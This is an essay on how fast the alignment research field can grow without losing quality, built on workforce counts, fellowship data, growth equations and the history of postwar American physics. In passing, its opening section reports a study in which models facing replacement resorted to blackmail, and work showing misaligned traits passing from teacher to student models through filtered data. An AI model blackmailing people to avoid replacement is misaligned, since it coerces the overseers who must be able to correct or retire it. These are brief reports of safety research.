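# Scaling the alignment research workforce quickly without diluting research quality

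## The alignment workforce and the problem of growing it

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The field is young and its workforce is small, but it has grown quickly since about 2020, mostly by taking in people at the start of their careers. These newcomers need training from experienced researchers, who are scarce. Older sciences have also had to work out how many newcomers a field can absorb in a few years before its work, or its judgment about which work to do, gets worse.

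Much of the daily work looks like experimental science on language models. A researcher sets up a situation, runs the model through it many times, and looks for behavior that nobody asked for. In one project from a training program at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, models from several companies faced replacement or a conflict between goals, and some resorted to blackmail. In another, newcomers had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student developed the same preference. Misaligned behavior can spread between models in the same way, even when the data is carefully filtered, but only if the teacher and student share the same base model.

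Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity means. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that now spends much of its time catching misbehavior that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes after something has gone wrong. This work is increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a person who reads the written reasoning catches less.

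A good student can learn the programming and statistics for alignment research from courses. Deciding which experiment to run is harder to teach because it takes research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on and to judge which approaches are promising. Researchers with equal technical skill can differ in taste. It is mostly tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working beside someone who has it and find hard to write down.

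Growing the alignment workforce depends heavily on the supply of mentors, the experienced researchers who supervise newcomers' research. Mentor capacity is the number of newcomers a field's mentors can supervise at once without the supervision getting worse. If a field takes in more newcomers than that, some may have to wait for a mentor or work without one.

Dilution is a fall in the typical quality of a field's research or judgment caused by the field's growth. If a choir of twenty good singers takes in sixty beginners, the choir will sound worse even though the original twenty sing as well as before. Its admission standards could also fall a year later, when the beginners help run the auditions.

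People usually enter alignment research in steps. They take an introductory course, then perhaps a bootcamp in technical skills, then a fellowship, and some then get a job. A fellowship is a funded, fixed-term place in which a newcomer does research, usually under a mentor. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known fellowships, offered ten weeks in autumn 2026 with $5,000 a month for living expenses, $8,000 a month for computing, and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. It has moved to three cohorts a year to expand capacity. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026. Most of the programs in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a public list of ways into the field, require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning, but many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Running these programs is called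 field-building, which means work meant to enlarge or strengthen a research field.

### How many people there are, and how many are coming

In September 2025 roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and about 500 more on governance, policy and advocacy. AI safety is a broader category than alignment. Alignment research makes up a large part of the technical work, which also includes areas such as defending models against users who try to trick them into breaking their rules. The totals are sums of headcounts at more than a hundred organizations, and each headcount is an informed guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work.

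In the same data, the technical workforce grew by about 21% a year. That is probably too low, because the calculation gives each organization its present size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. Inflating the early years makes later growth look slower. An older estimate put the technical workforce at 300 in 2022. The figure doubled in three years, which is growth of 26% a year, though some of the increase may just reflect a more thorough search.

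The estimate of the field's size is less reliable than the estimate of its growth rate. The count omits most university researchers who work on safety in groups without "safety" in their names, as well as many Chinese institutes. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but someone who works there counts about 18. The newer count also includes more people in the early years than the older one did, which suggests that each new search finds researchers who had already been working for some time. If this pattern holds, the true current figure is 50 to 100% higher than the count, although a change of method explains part of the difference between the two counts.

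Nobody seems to have published a full recount for 2026, only partial figures. Olson (2026) suggested in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat, a site that summarizes AI news, the column's tally was about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI had 15 in the September 2025 count. A thirteenfold increase in six months is hard to believe, so the column's tally probably used a looser definition of "safety staff".

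Publications have grown much faster than headcount. The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 48 AI safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, a rise from 1% to 6% of all their papers. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, so the counts are approximate, but classification errors are very unlikely to explain such a large increase. Only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a traceable link to a known safety organization or funder. These figures are consistent with a core of several hundred people who work full-time on technical safety and a larger, looser group of academics who occasionally write a safety paper.

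If the core alignment workforce of 600 grows by 21 to 26%, it would reach about 750 people by autumn 2026. Correcting for the possible undercount might raise that to between 1,100 and 1,500.

An April 2026 estimate projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish technical research fellowships that year, with some hundreds more in governance. If four in five of the technical fellows stayed, which is roughly the share that programs report for their alumni, the field would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to its core of 750 in a single year, and about 70% of its members would be new. Newcomers would still be the majority if the field started with 1,500 researchers instead of 750. If all 750 shared the mentoring equally, including those who arrived last year, each would have to supervise about three fellows in twelve months.

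The field has not been absorbing people at nearly that rate. Growth of 21 to 26% on a base of 600 means 125 to 160 additional people a year, a tenth or less of what the fellowships would supply if most fellows stayed. Part of the gap arises because some fellows leave, while others start doctorates or take jobs at places that the count misses. Some people also complete more than one fellowship. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a researcher with a doctorate in alignment who had already completed two other technical fellowships, one of them MATS, so one person would account for three completions. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 may also be unreliable, since it came without a breakdown by program. Still, it would have to be too high by a very large factor to remove the strain on mentors.

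### What "quality" can mean

People who argue about whether growth harms quality often mean different things by "quality." Some mean the quality of the average paper, and complain that conferences are full of weak ones. Others think a science depends on a handful of discoveries, so they care about the best work and can tolerate any number of weak papers. Quality also depends on the choice of problems, because a field can produce careful papers, some of them brilliant, on questions that do not matter much. For alignment, that may be the worst failure, since the point of the work is to prevent harm.

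Growth can lower the average ability of a workforce while raising the ability of its best researcher, so a critic and a defender of the same expansion could both be right. For example, if a group of 100 researchers whose ability follows a bell curve adds 200 newcomers who are on average half a standard deviation weaker (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread), the group's average falls by a third of a standard deviation. But its best researcher will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the old average, up from about 2.5, because adding 200 people gives the group more chances of including somebody exceptional.

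However, the gain at the top is small, and it depends on the original hundred working as they did before. If the strongest of them spend their time supervising instead, the best work can get worse along with the average.

The choice of problems does not follow from either number. In interpretability, for example, two leading teams have recently changed what they work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Smith and seven colleagues in December 2025, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term program of fully understanding how networks work. A fellow who trained in 2024 may well have learned the older agenda. Research taste is valuable largely because it lets an experienced researcher drop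 one agenda and find another. Someone with ten weeks of training in one method may not be able to do this, and a field that has just taken in two thousand such people could keep working on outdated problems for some time.

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg calls each fellowship project a bet. Garg gathered the public project lists of four programs (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) to see where the field is betting on the next set of researchers. Mentors make those bets when they write the project descriptions, months before the fellows arrive.

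Extra people also don't spread evenly across the problems. Between 2019 and 2026, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 999. Over the whole period, 657 papers were on interpretability and nine were on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to get around its overseers. The true imbalance is surely smaller, because much safety work appears in reports and blog posts rather than conference proceedings, and the right split is debatable. Still, even with a hundredfold increase in papers, at least one subject received very few. Growth could also bring attention to neglected problems, since newcomers from other sciences sometimes notice one that insiders have overlooked for years.

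### Three positions, and why history comes into it

Views on what to do fall into roughly three camps. The first would grow the field as fast as funding allows, because it considers a shortage of researchers more dangerous than having some weak ones. The second would grow it only as fast as the supply of mentors allows, because it believes unsupervised newcomers do not become reliable researchers. The third would concentrate on finding and supporting a few exceptional people, because it believes they produce most of the progress.

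At least some employers are currently limited more by the supply of people than by money. METR, a nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do, has offered salaries of up to $503,000 and still had only 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR can raise the funds to become many times larger but is held back by the supply of people, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article from the Chinese finance site 金融界. METR is only one organization, and its hiring bar is high, but its experience suggests that a bigger budget alone may not be enough.

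The funding may not last, either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and how much safety funding would be lost as a result, since many donors hold their wealth in AI. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low". If the field expands to match funding at its peak, it may have to shrink again when thousands of its people are only half-trained.

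Alignment's own record can't yet settle whether rapid growth dilutes research quality, because its largest cohorts are only now finishing and it takes years to find out whether someone has good research taste. Other sciences have longer records. American physics expanded very fast after 1945. Funders elsewhere paid scientists to move into new fields or paid universities to open new departments, and biomedical research funding has changed suddenly. In cases like these, researchers can look up what became of the students and how teaching changed when the classes filled.

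These cases are not a random sample, and it is hard to see how anyone could draw one. A case is usable only if somebody kept records, and institutions are more inclined to keep records and fund histories of programs they are proud of. A field that grew too fast and collapsed may have left neither records nor a name. People also choose these cases because they resemble alignment in that demand rose suddenly, teachers were few, and many recruits came from elsewhere. The cases can therefore show how growth damages a field's teaching or judgment, and what has protected it, but they are a poor guide to how often the damage happens.

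Timelines are also shorter in alignment. Lindsey's team now favors work that should affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A physics doctorate takes longer than that, and setting up a new university department takes much longer, so some of what worked in the older sciences may be too slow.

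## What simple models say about how fast a field can grow

A field that trains its own researchers grows somewhat like a population. Experienced people train newcomers, and some of those newcomers go on to train others, so growth depends on how many people each trainer trains and how long newcomers take to become trainers. A short equation can describe this, and another can describe how the average newcomer changes when programs admit more people. Both need numbers that nobody has measured well for alignment, so they are better for comparing options than for forecasting.

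The economist Edith Penrose made a similar argument about companies in 1959. As *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (2007) recounts, managers with experience inside a firm limit how fast it can grow, because they have to know and approve its plans and new managers cannot immediately work with them as a team. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* explains that, as a result, a firm that has just grown fast should slow down, because its experienced managers cannot keep up with the extra demands.

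### Mentors who train mentors

Let M(t) be the number of mentors in a field at time t, in years. Suppose that each mentor takes on c people a year who will later become mentors, and that each of them needs D years to get there. The people who become mentors today started D years ago, when the field had only M(t − D) mentors to take them on. The number of mentors therefore grows at the rate

dM/dt = c·M(t − D)

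Take a field with 100 mentors and nobody in training, and let c = 1 and D = 4. For four years the number of mentors stays at 100. Then the first trainees qualify, at a rate of 100 a year, and the field has 500 mentors after eight years and 1,700 after twelve. From there growth settles into a steady exponential, M(t) = M₀·e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. Substituting this into the equation and canceling the common factor leaves

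g = c·e^(−gD)

Because g is on both sides, it is easiest to find by trial and error. For c = 1 and D = 4, it is about 0.30, which means 35% more mentors each year. If trainees could mentor from their first day, the field would double every eight months with the same c. The delay slows growth so much because the people qualifying now started when the field was only 30% of its present size.

| Future mentors per mentor per year (c) | Years to become a mentor (D) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time | Trainees per mentor at any one time | Mentors with under two years' experience of mentoring |
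|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 2.3 years | 2.3 | 45% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 4.0 | 55% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 1.3 | 57% |

In this example, halving the time it takes to become a mentor speeds growth slightly more than doubling the number of trainees. It also leaves mentors with 1.3 trainees at a time instead of four. If supervision gets worse when mentors have too many trainees, shorter training is the safer way to get this growth, provided two years is enough to train a mentor.

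Halving D increases growth more than doubling c only if c times D is more than about 2.8 (exactly 4 ln 2). It is 4 in the example, but may well be below 2.8 in alignment. If mentors have stayed a constant share of the technical AI safety workforce, which has grown 21 to 26% a year, and take four years to train, each has produced a future mentor roughly every two years, so c is between 0.4 and 0.6. At those values, doubling c would add slightly more growth than halving D, though it would still put a heavier load on mentors.

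Faster growth also means less experienced mentors, as the last column of the table shows. This could dilute research quality even if every trainee learned as much as before, because so many mentors would have only just started teaching.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has discussed making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Tenfold growth requires a growth rate of 0.29, almost exactly the first case in the table, and hundredfold growth requires 0.58. At that higher rate, with four years of training, each mentor would have to take on nearly six future mentors a year and supervise nine people at once. Kidd (2025) estimates in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the number of working researchers is actually growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, which would make the field about six times as large in eight years.

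### What the equation leaves out

If a fraction a of mentors quit each year, the equation becomes g + a = c·e^(−gD). In the first case, a 10% annual loss lowers the growth rate from 0.30 to 0.26. Losing trainees can slow growth more, since c counts only those who go on to mentor. If half the trainees drop out, c falls to 0.5 and the growth rate falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

Early departures seem to be normal in science. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, split the field's growth of about 7% a year into an entry rate of perhaps 17% and an exit rate of 10%. Most authors who had published only one or two papers never published again. A program that counts its graduates as new researchers may therefore include many who will soon leave.

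Doctoral training gives some idea of how large c can be. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, calculated that an American engineering professor graduates 7.8 new doctors over a career. Over thirty years, that is about one every four years, so the value c = 1 used in the worked cases is high by university standards. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* gives averages by field for 2006–2021, which range from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering.

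If the number of professors' posts stays the same, only one of the 7.8 graduates, or 12.8%, can take over the professor's post. Discover's *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates* objected that many graduates do not want to be professors, so a high ratio need not mean that universities train too many people. The objection is fair, and it also means that neither 7.8 nor 1 is a good estimate of c. Estimating c would require counting the graduates who are willing and able to supervise others.

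In U.S. academic science, jobs rather than mentors limit growth. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* simulates faculty openings as the posts that people vacate plus any new ones that universities add, so extra trainees only lengthen the queue. A limit on jobs may also have held back AI governance. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) found that a straight line fits the growth of the non-technical workforce well from 2010 to 2025, although growth picked up around 2023. If mentors had been the only limit, growth should have accelerated throughout.

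According to Price, science as a whole has doubled every 10 to 15 years, far more slowly than any case in the table. Goodstein (1994) argued in *The Big Crunch* that even this exponential growth had ended about 25 years earlier. Sudden surges of money also have adjustment costs, which the equation omits.

Other omissions make the equation too pessimistic. Some people arrive already senior, and a yearly inflow equal to 10% of the existing mentors would raise the growth rate in the first case from 0.30 to 0.35. Technology companies can grow quickly partly because they hire people who already know how to program. A young field can also use mentors from neighboring fields. A student might do a doctorate on some other AI topic under a good supervisor and then move to alignment, though it would take several years for that student to join the field.

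The most serious omission is probably that c and D affect each other. A mentor who takes on twice as many people has less time for each, and they may take longer to become independent. If raising c from 1 to 2 lengthens D from four years to 6.3, the growth rate stays at 0.30. Whether larger groups slow people down this much would have to be measured.

### Why it takes so long to learn

D would be short if newcomers could learn research from documents. But the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that skilled people know much that they cannot put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps their balance through many small movements, and can ride perfectly well without knowing what those movements are, or even with a wrong idea of them. The cyclist relies on the movements while paying attention to the ride, and concentrating on them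 makes the ride worse.

Polanyi thought expert judgment works the same way. Medical students can memorize the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher. Becoming an expert at classifying insects also takes years of practice.

Coaches break skills into parts and teach the parts. Polanyi accepted that studying the parts can help with training, but pointed out that the learner must still discover how to put them together. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules "which are not explicitly known to the master himself". If so, even a willing mentor cannot write down everything an apprentice needs to learn.

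The sociologist Harry Collins found evidence for this in a case where success was easy to check. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread to Britain.

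Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that learned the technique did so through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Twice, people told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

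The experts often did not know which details mattered. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminum banister rail. In a later case, Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire crystals, and succeeded only after a group from Glasgow visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team came to Glasgow.

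Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of this, because some of the laser builders deliberately withheld information from their competitors. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always gives enough to prove that the authors have done something, but never enough for others to copy it. A field that publishes its code and its failed experiments should lose less knowledge this way. Collins also acknowledges that he chose the laser because it suited his argument. The technique was new, so few people had picked up the relevant skills as students, and much of the know-how was visible in the equipment.

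Still, better writing probably would not have removed the need for contact. One later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it telephoned the authors first and changed its electrode material after the call.

The laser story suggests that experienced scientists from a neighboring field may have a much smaller D in the growth equation than new graduates, at least for learning a technique. Only four of the twelve transfers of knowledge involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period, and laboratories that already had related expertise tended to need fewer visits. Research taste is harder to learn, because a laser builder soon finds out whether the laser works, while someone learning to choose problems may wait years to find out whether they chose well.

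The story is less encouraging about c. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries became a burden. One of the laser's inventors said requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped development for a full year.

A field could try to spare its best researchers by training other people as research managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) argues that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. That is compatible with the laser study, where the successful teachers had built a working laser but not necessarily the best one. A manager who had never done any research would be more like the people in that study who had all the details but could not pass on the skill.

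### Admitting more people

Even with enough mentors, a program that grows has to admit people it would previously have rejected. How much this lowers the average quality of its participants depends on how well the program can tell stronger applicants from weaker ones.

Suppose applicants' later research performance follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. A program gives each applicant a score, also on a bell curve, and admits the top fraction p. The score's predictive validity, r, is its correlation with later performance. Admission is effectively random when r is 0 and selects exactly the applicants who will perform best when r is 1.

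Call the cutoff score z, and let φ(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The average score of the people above the cutoff is φ(z)/p. Since the score predicts performance only in part, their average performance is lower by the factor r:

average performance of those admitted = r·φ(z)/p

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, accepting 3% of applicants would put the cutoff 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. Those admitted would average 2.27 standard deviations above the mean in score and 1.13 in performance. Accepting 10% would lower the cutoff to 1.28, the average score to 1.75 and the average performance to 0.88.

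So the program can more than triple its intake with a moderate loss in quality: the average admit falls from about the 87th percentile of applicants to the 81st. If the score predicts quality less well, the loss is smaller, because selection was achieving less to begin with. At r = 0.3, the average falls only from 0.68 to 0.53 standard deviations above the applicant mean.

A larger pool can offset the loss completely. A program that takes 30 people from 1,000 applicants could take 100 from about 3,300 and still admit 3%, and the average would not fall if the new applicants were as good as the old ones. The new applicants may be weaker if the best candidates were already applying. The program could also admit 10% and keep its average if the whole pool improved by a quarter of a standard deviation, or if better assessment raised r from 0.5 to about 0.65.

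The number of excellent people admitted may also matter more than the average quality of the group. If excellent applicants are those whose later performance would be at least two standard deviations above the pool's mean, about 23 of 1,000 applicants are excellent. With r = 0.5, a program that admits 30 people gets about five excellent ones, and a program that admits 100 gets about ten. The share of excellent people falls from 16% to 10%, but their number doubles, and more than half of the excellent applicants are still rejected.

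Mentors spend more time on these extra people for each excellent researcher produced. The first 30 places yield one excellent researcher for every six fellows, but the next 70 yield only one for every thirteen. Whether the extra places are worthwhile depends on how valuable an excellent researcher is, and on whether the other twelve fellows do useful work or take supervision away from someone who would.

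MATS has become more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If the applicant pool stayed the same and selection scores had a correlation of 0.5 with ability, this should have raised the average fellow from 0.55 to 1.06 standard deviations above the applicant mean. Kidd reports that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements have improved, and argues that a growing field can protect its quality by keeping high standards for grants and advanced programs.

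A commenter on Kidd's essay strongly disagreed, arguing that the median MATS participant has become worse over the last few cohorts and that many can no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called that claim incorrect, based on personal experience, but agreed that fellows now probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. Kidd and the commenter are partly measuring different things, since a fellow can be a better engineer than earlier fellows but have a poorer sense of which problems matter.

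The commenter also thought that filters get worse as a field becomes more attractive, because people who want its money and jobs learn to look like what the selectors want. In the formula, r would fall as the number of applicants rises. If r had dropped from 0.5 to 0.26 between 2022 and 2025, the much lower acceptance rate at MATS would have brought no improvement. The public exchange doesn't show whether that happened, but the possibility makes an acceptance rate weak evidence of quality.

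### Whether eminent scientists keep pace

A bell curve may describe scientific achievement poorly. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis* describes a long-known pattern in which only about one of every 100 scientists who publish at least one paper will publish ten. If a few people account for most of the progress, the value of growing the field depends on how many more of those people it brings in.

Derek Price, a historian of science, argued that as the number of scientists rises, the number of high-quality scientists rises more slowly. In a 1965 paper, Price based this on a publishing pattern in which about half of a field's papers come from roughly the square root of its authors. In a country with a million publishing scientists, about 1,000 would write half the papers. Price guessed that they would also produce 70 to 80% of the important content.

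If the number of researchers in a field's core is the square root of the total number, the field has to quadruple in size to double its core. Growing from 600 researchers to 2,400 would increase the core from about 24 people to 49. The other 1,775 newcomers would join what Price described as an almost endless population around a small hard core.

But the square-root pattern describes how output is divided among researchers. If the 2,400 researchers are individually just as good as the 600 were, four times as many will pass any fixed standard of quality, however many of them write half the papers. The pattern therefore cannot show by itself that newcomers are worse. Showing that would require comparing people who entered when a field was growing quickly with people who entered when it was not.

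The number of new assistant professors in American doctoral physics departments rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell sharply. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, counted these appointments each year from 1963 to 1975 and checked whether the new professors' published work was cited in their first three years. The share with cited work stayed roughly constant, though it should have dropped during the boom and recovered afterwards if the large cohorts had included many weak people. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute to their field rises in proportion to the number who enter it.

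This is good evidence that universities had not run out of capable physicists, but it only partly answers Price. A single citation in three years is a low standard, and a cohort could meet it as often as before while containing fewer people who would go on to do outstanding work. The physicists had also finished their doctorates and won posts in research departments, so several rounds of selection had already removed many of the weakest. People who enter a field after a ten-week fellowship have been through fewer rounds of selection.

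### The missing numbers

A field's growth rate is not enough to determine c and D separately. If alignment researchers need two years to become mentors instead of four, the same growth of 21 to 26% a year implies that each mentor produces a future mentor about every three years. The two cases call for different policies, and telling them apart would require following groups of fellows until they either supervise others or leave.

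To use the selection formula, a program needs r, which it can estimate only by comparing its admission scores with what people did years later. It also needs some idea of how good its applicants are. It can easily count applications, but it does not know how the extra thousand applicants compare with the first.

Even M, the number of mentors, is uncertain. Applications to mentor at MATS have been growing by 50% a year, twice the growth rate Kidd reports for working researchers. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 and 27% of them for winter 2026. If most of those it turned away could supervise well, the field has more mentors than its programs are using. Many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, which would be odd if a shortage of mentors were limiting them. Their admission standards may be the tighter limit, or they may have too few mentors they trust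 to fill their stated capacity.

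## American physics after 1945: a rapid expansion and its effect on teaching

The growth equation gives the number of trainees per mentor, but not what mentors do when that number gets too high. American physicists had this problem after the Second World War. David Kaiser, a historian of science at MIT, has studied their lecture notes, examinations, textbooks and departmental letters to learn how their teaching changed during and after the boom.

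### How fast physics grew

From 1890 to 1941, the number of physics doctorates that American universities awarded each year doubled about every 13 years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, as Kaiser found in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012).

That pace partly reflects a very low starting point in 1945. Many students had left for the armed forces or for war projects such as radar and the atomic bomb, and some of them presumably finished their doctorates a few years late. Growth looks steadier over a longer period. French's *Fifty years of physics education* gives about 100 physics doctorates in 1930, and Physics Today (2018) gives 500 in 1955, a doubling every 11 years. The number then tripled to about 1,500 in 1970.

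As enrollments rose, graduate physics classes grew. In the 1930s about two dozen people at a time attended Robert Oppenheimer's graduate course on quantum mechanics at Berkeley. By the mid-1950s such courses typically had 40 to 60 students, and at Berkeley and MIT they had over 100. Berkeley's department chair called classes of that size "a disgrace". The number of universities awarding physics doctorates also rose, from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

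Between 1950 and 1963, the number of American scientists and engineers with doctorates rose from 45,000 to 106,000, or about 7% a year. The technical AI safety workforce has grown three to four times as fast, though from a base of only a few hundred people.

The military and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman cited in *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020). The supply of physicists also influenced which machines the commission built. In 1948 its scientific advisers thought one large accelerator would be enough, but the commission built two to protect physicists' morale. A 1951 memo proposed one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists who were able and eager to use one.

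Physics expanded without recruiting very widely. Women earned about 16% of physics bachelor's degrees in the 1930s and 4% in the 1950s, and their share of doctorates fell from 4% to 2%. These shares fell partly because the government paid for millions of male veterans to study. But departments and employers also discouraged or excluded people, and one 1953 advertisement for a physics teacher was open only to white male citizens. A field that needs many more good people but ignores most of the population has to accept weaker applicants from the rest.

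Some physicists at the time worried about standards. In *The quality of education in physics*, Harnwell (1951) described a "bull market for physicists" and warned that the country's science depended on keeping educational standards high. Harnwell wanted universities to attract more of the best researchers into teaching, and thought a second-rate scientist would be better off in another job.

### The misread number behind the fellowships

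In the 1950s two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, studied how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training. Both warned readers not to rely on the totals. Soviet courses were often extremely narrow, and standards were uneven. By 1955 about a third of the students were taking extension or correspondence courses, some with a single instructor for 80 people. Korol refused to print Soviet and American figures side by side, but DeWitt printed them with long warnings. His figures seemed to show that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many graduates a year in engineering and applied science as the United States.

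DeWitt's published tables showed that that category included agriculture and health but left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Replacing agriculture and health with science and mathematics, using the same tables, shrank the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. The tables also showed that the United States was producing twice as many physics graduates as the Soviet Union.

Newspapers and officials repeated the "two to three times" figure without the warnings. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, leading physicists used the figure to argue for more training. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, repeated it on the radio. Someone had penciled questions about its source in the margin of his typescript, but the figure stayed in the talk.

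Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958. It provided about $1 billion (roughly $8 billion in 2011 dollars) and paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships in its first four years, or 1,750 a year. American universities had been awarding 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined, so Kaiser describes the act as a 70% increase in the nation's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences. That figure is probably too high, because it compares new fellowships with completed degrees, and more students start a doctorate than finish one. The act also supported other subjects, such as foreign area studies.

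The act seems to have changed the course of American physics. Doctorates had leveled off in the 1950s but rose steeply again after Sputnik. In Britain, which had no such act, physics doctorates grew only as fast as those in other subjects over the following decade. American demographics do not explain the difference, because the share of the population aged 25 to 29 was falling while physics doctorates were rising.

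### What changed in the classroom

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles, gives only probabilities for what a measurement will show. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this means. In the 1930s Oppenheimer spent nearly a fifth of his Berkeley course on such questions, and examiners at Caltech asked doctoral students to discuss the nature of observation.

By the 1950s most American teachers had dropped the paradoxes of quantum mechanics from their courses. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) draws on notebooks in which Caltech students recorded their oral exam questions for one another from 1929 to 1969. One student, who had prepared from the older entries, complained in 1953 that studying paradoxes had been "of no use in the exam". Others advised later students to memorize the standard calculations.

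Edward Gerjuoy, a former student of Oppenheimer's, suggested that teachers dropped the conceptual questions first because lectures on them left students baffled and hardly knowing what to write down. A teacher can demonstrate a calculation to a hundred people almost as easily as to ten, and can grade it quickly. Helping a student see why a question is hard takes conversation, and each student gets less of that in a class of a hundred.

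To test the link with class size, Kaiser collected lecture notes from first-year graduate courses on quantum mechanics. The endnotes of *Quantum Legacies* list nine courses, taught between 1950 and 1961. Kaiser estimated most enrollments from the number of doctorates each department awarded four or five years later, and the estimates matched the surviving class lists.

| Style of course | Average enrollment | Share of notes on interpretation |
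|---|---|---|
| "Philosophical" | 12.7 (± 5.7) | 12.8% (± 1.4) |
| "Pragmatic" | 39.3 (± 13.4) | 2.6% (± 1.5) |

The pragmatic classes were three times as large, and their teachers spent a fifth as much of the course on conceptual questions. In a lecture, Kaiser (2020) told MIT students to take these numbers with "grains of salt". The sample is small. Kaiser also seems to have grouped the courses by style, which guarantees a gap in the last column, so the informative result is the difference in class size.

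The teachers differed in other ways too. Enrico Fermi at Chicago, Bethe at Cornell and Richard Feynman at Caltech all taught pragmatic courses, while the philosophical courses were at Duke, Nebraska and Minnesota. Large classes tended to be in famous departments, where students may have picked up research taste from the people around them, whatever the lectures covered.

Kaiser's second test used textbooks. American physicists published 33 textbooks on quantum mechanics for first-year graduate students between 1949 and 1979, with 6,261 homework problems in total. Kaiser and several assistants sorted every problem by whether it called for a calculation or an answer in words. Only about 10% called for words, but the share was around half in some books published after enrollments collapsed in the early 1970s.

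Two of the early books took opposite approaches. Leonard Schiff's *Quantum Mechanics* (1949) introduces the theory's central equation on page 21, and reviewers admired its homework problems. David Bohm's *Quantum Theory* (1951) spends several chapters on conceptual puzzles before reaching the same equation on page 191. Both authors had worked with Oppenheimer, and both books got excellent reviews. Schiff's became the standard text and went through two more editions, while Bohm's had no second edition and wasn't reprinted until 1989.

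Bohm's textbook also had disadvantages unrelated to class size. Bohm had refused to name names to the congressional committee investigating communists, lost his post at Princeton within months of the book's publication, and left for Brazil. Schiff became head of the physics department at Stanford and editor of an influential series of textbooks. With its author in exile, Bohm's book would probably have struggled against Schiff's even in small classes.

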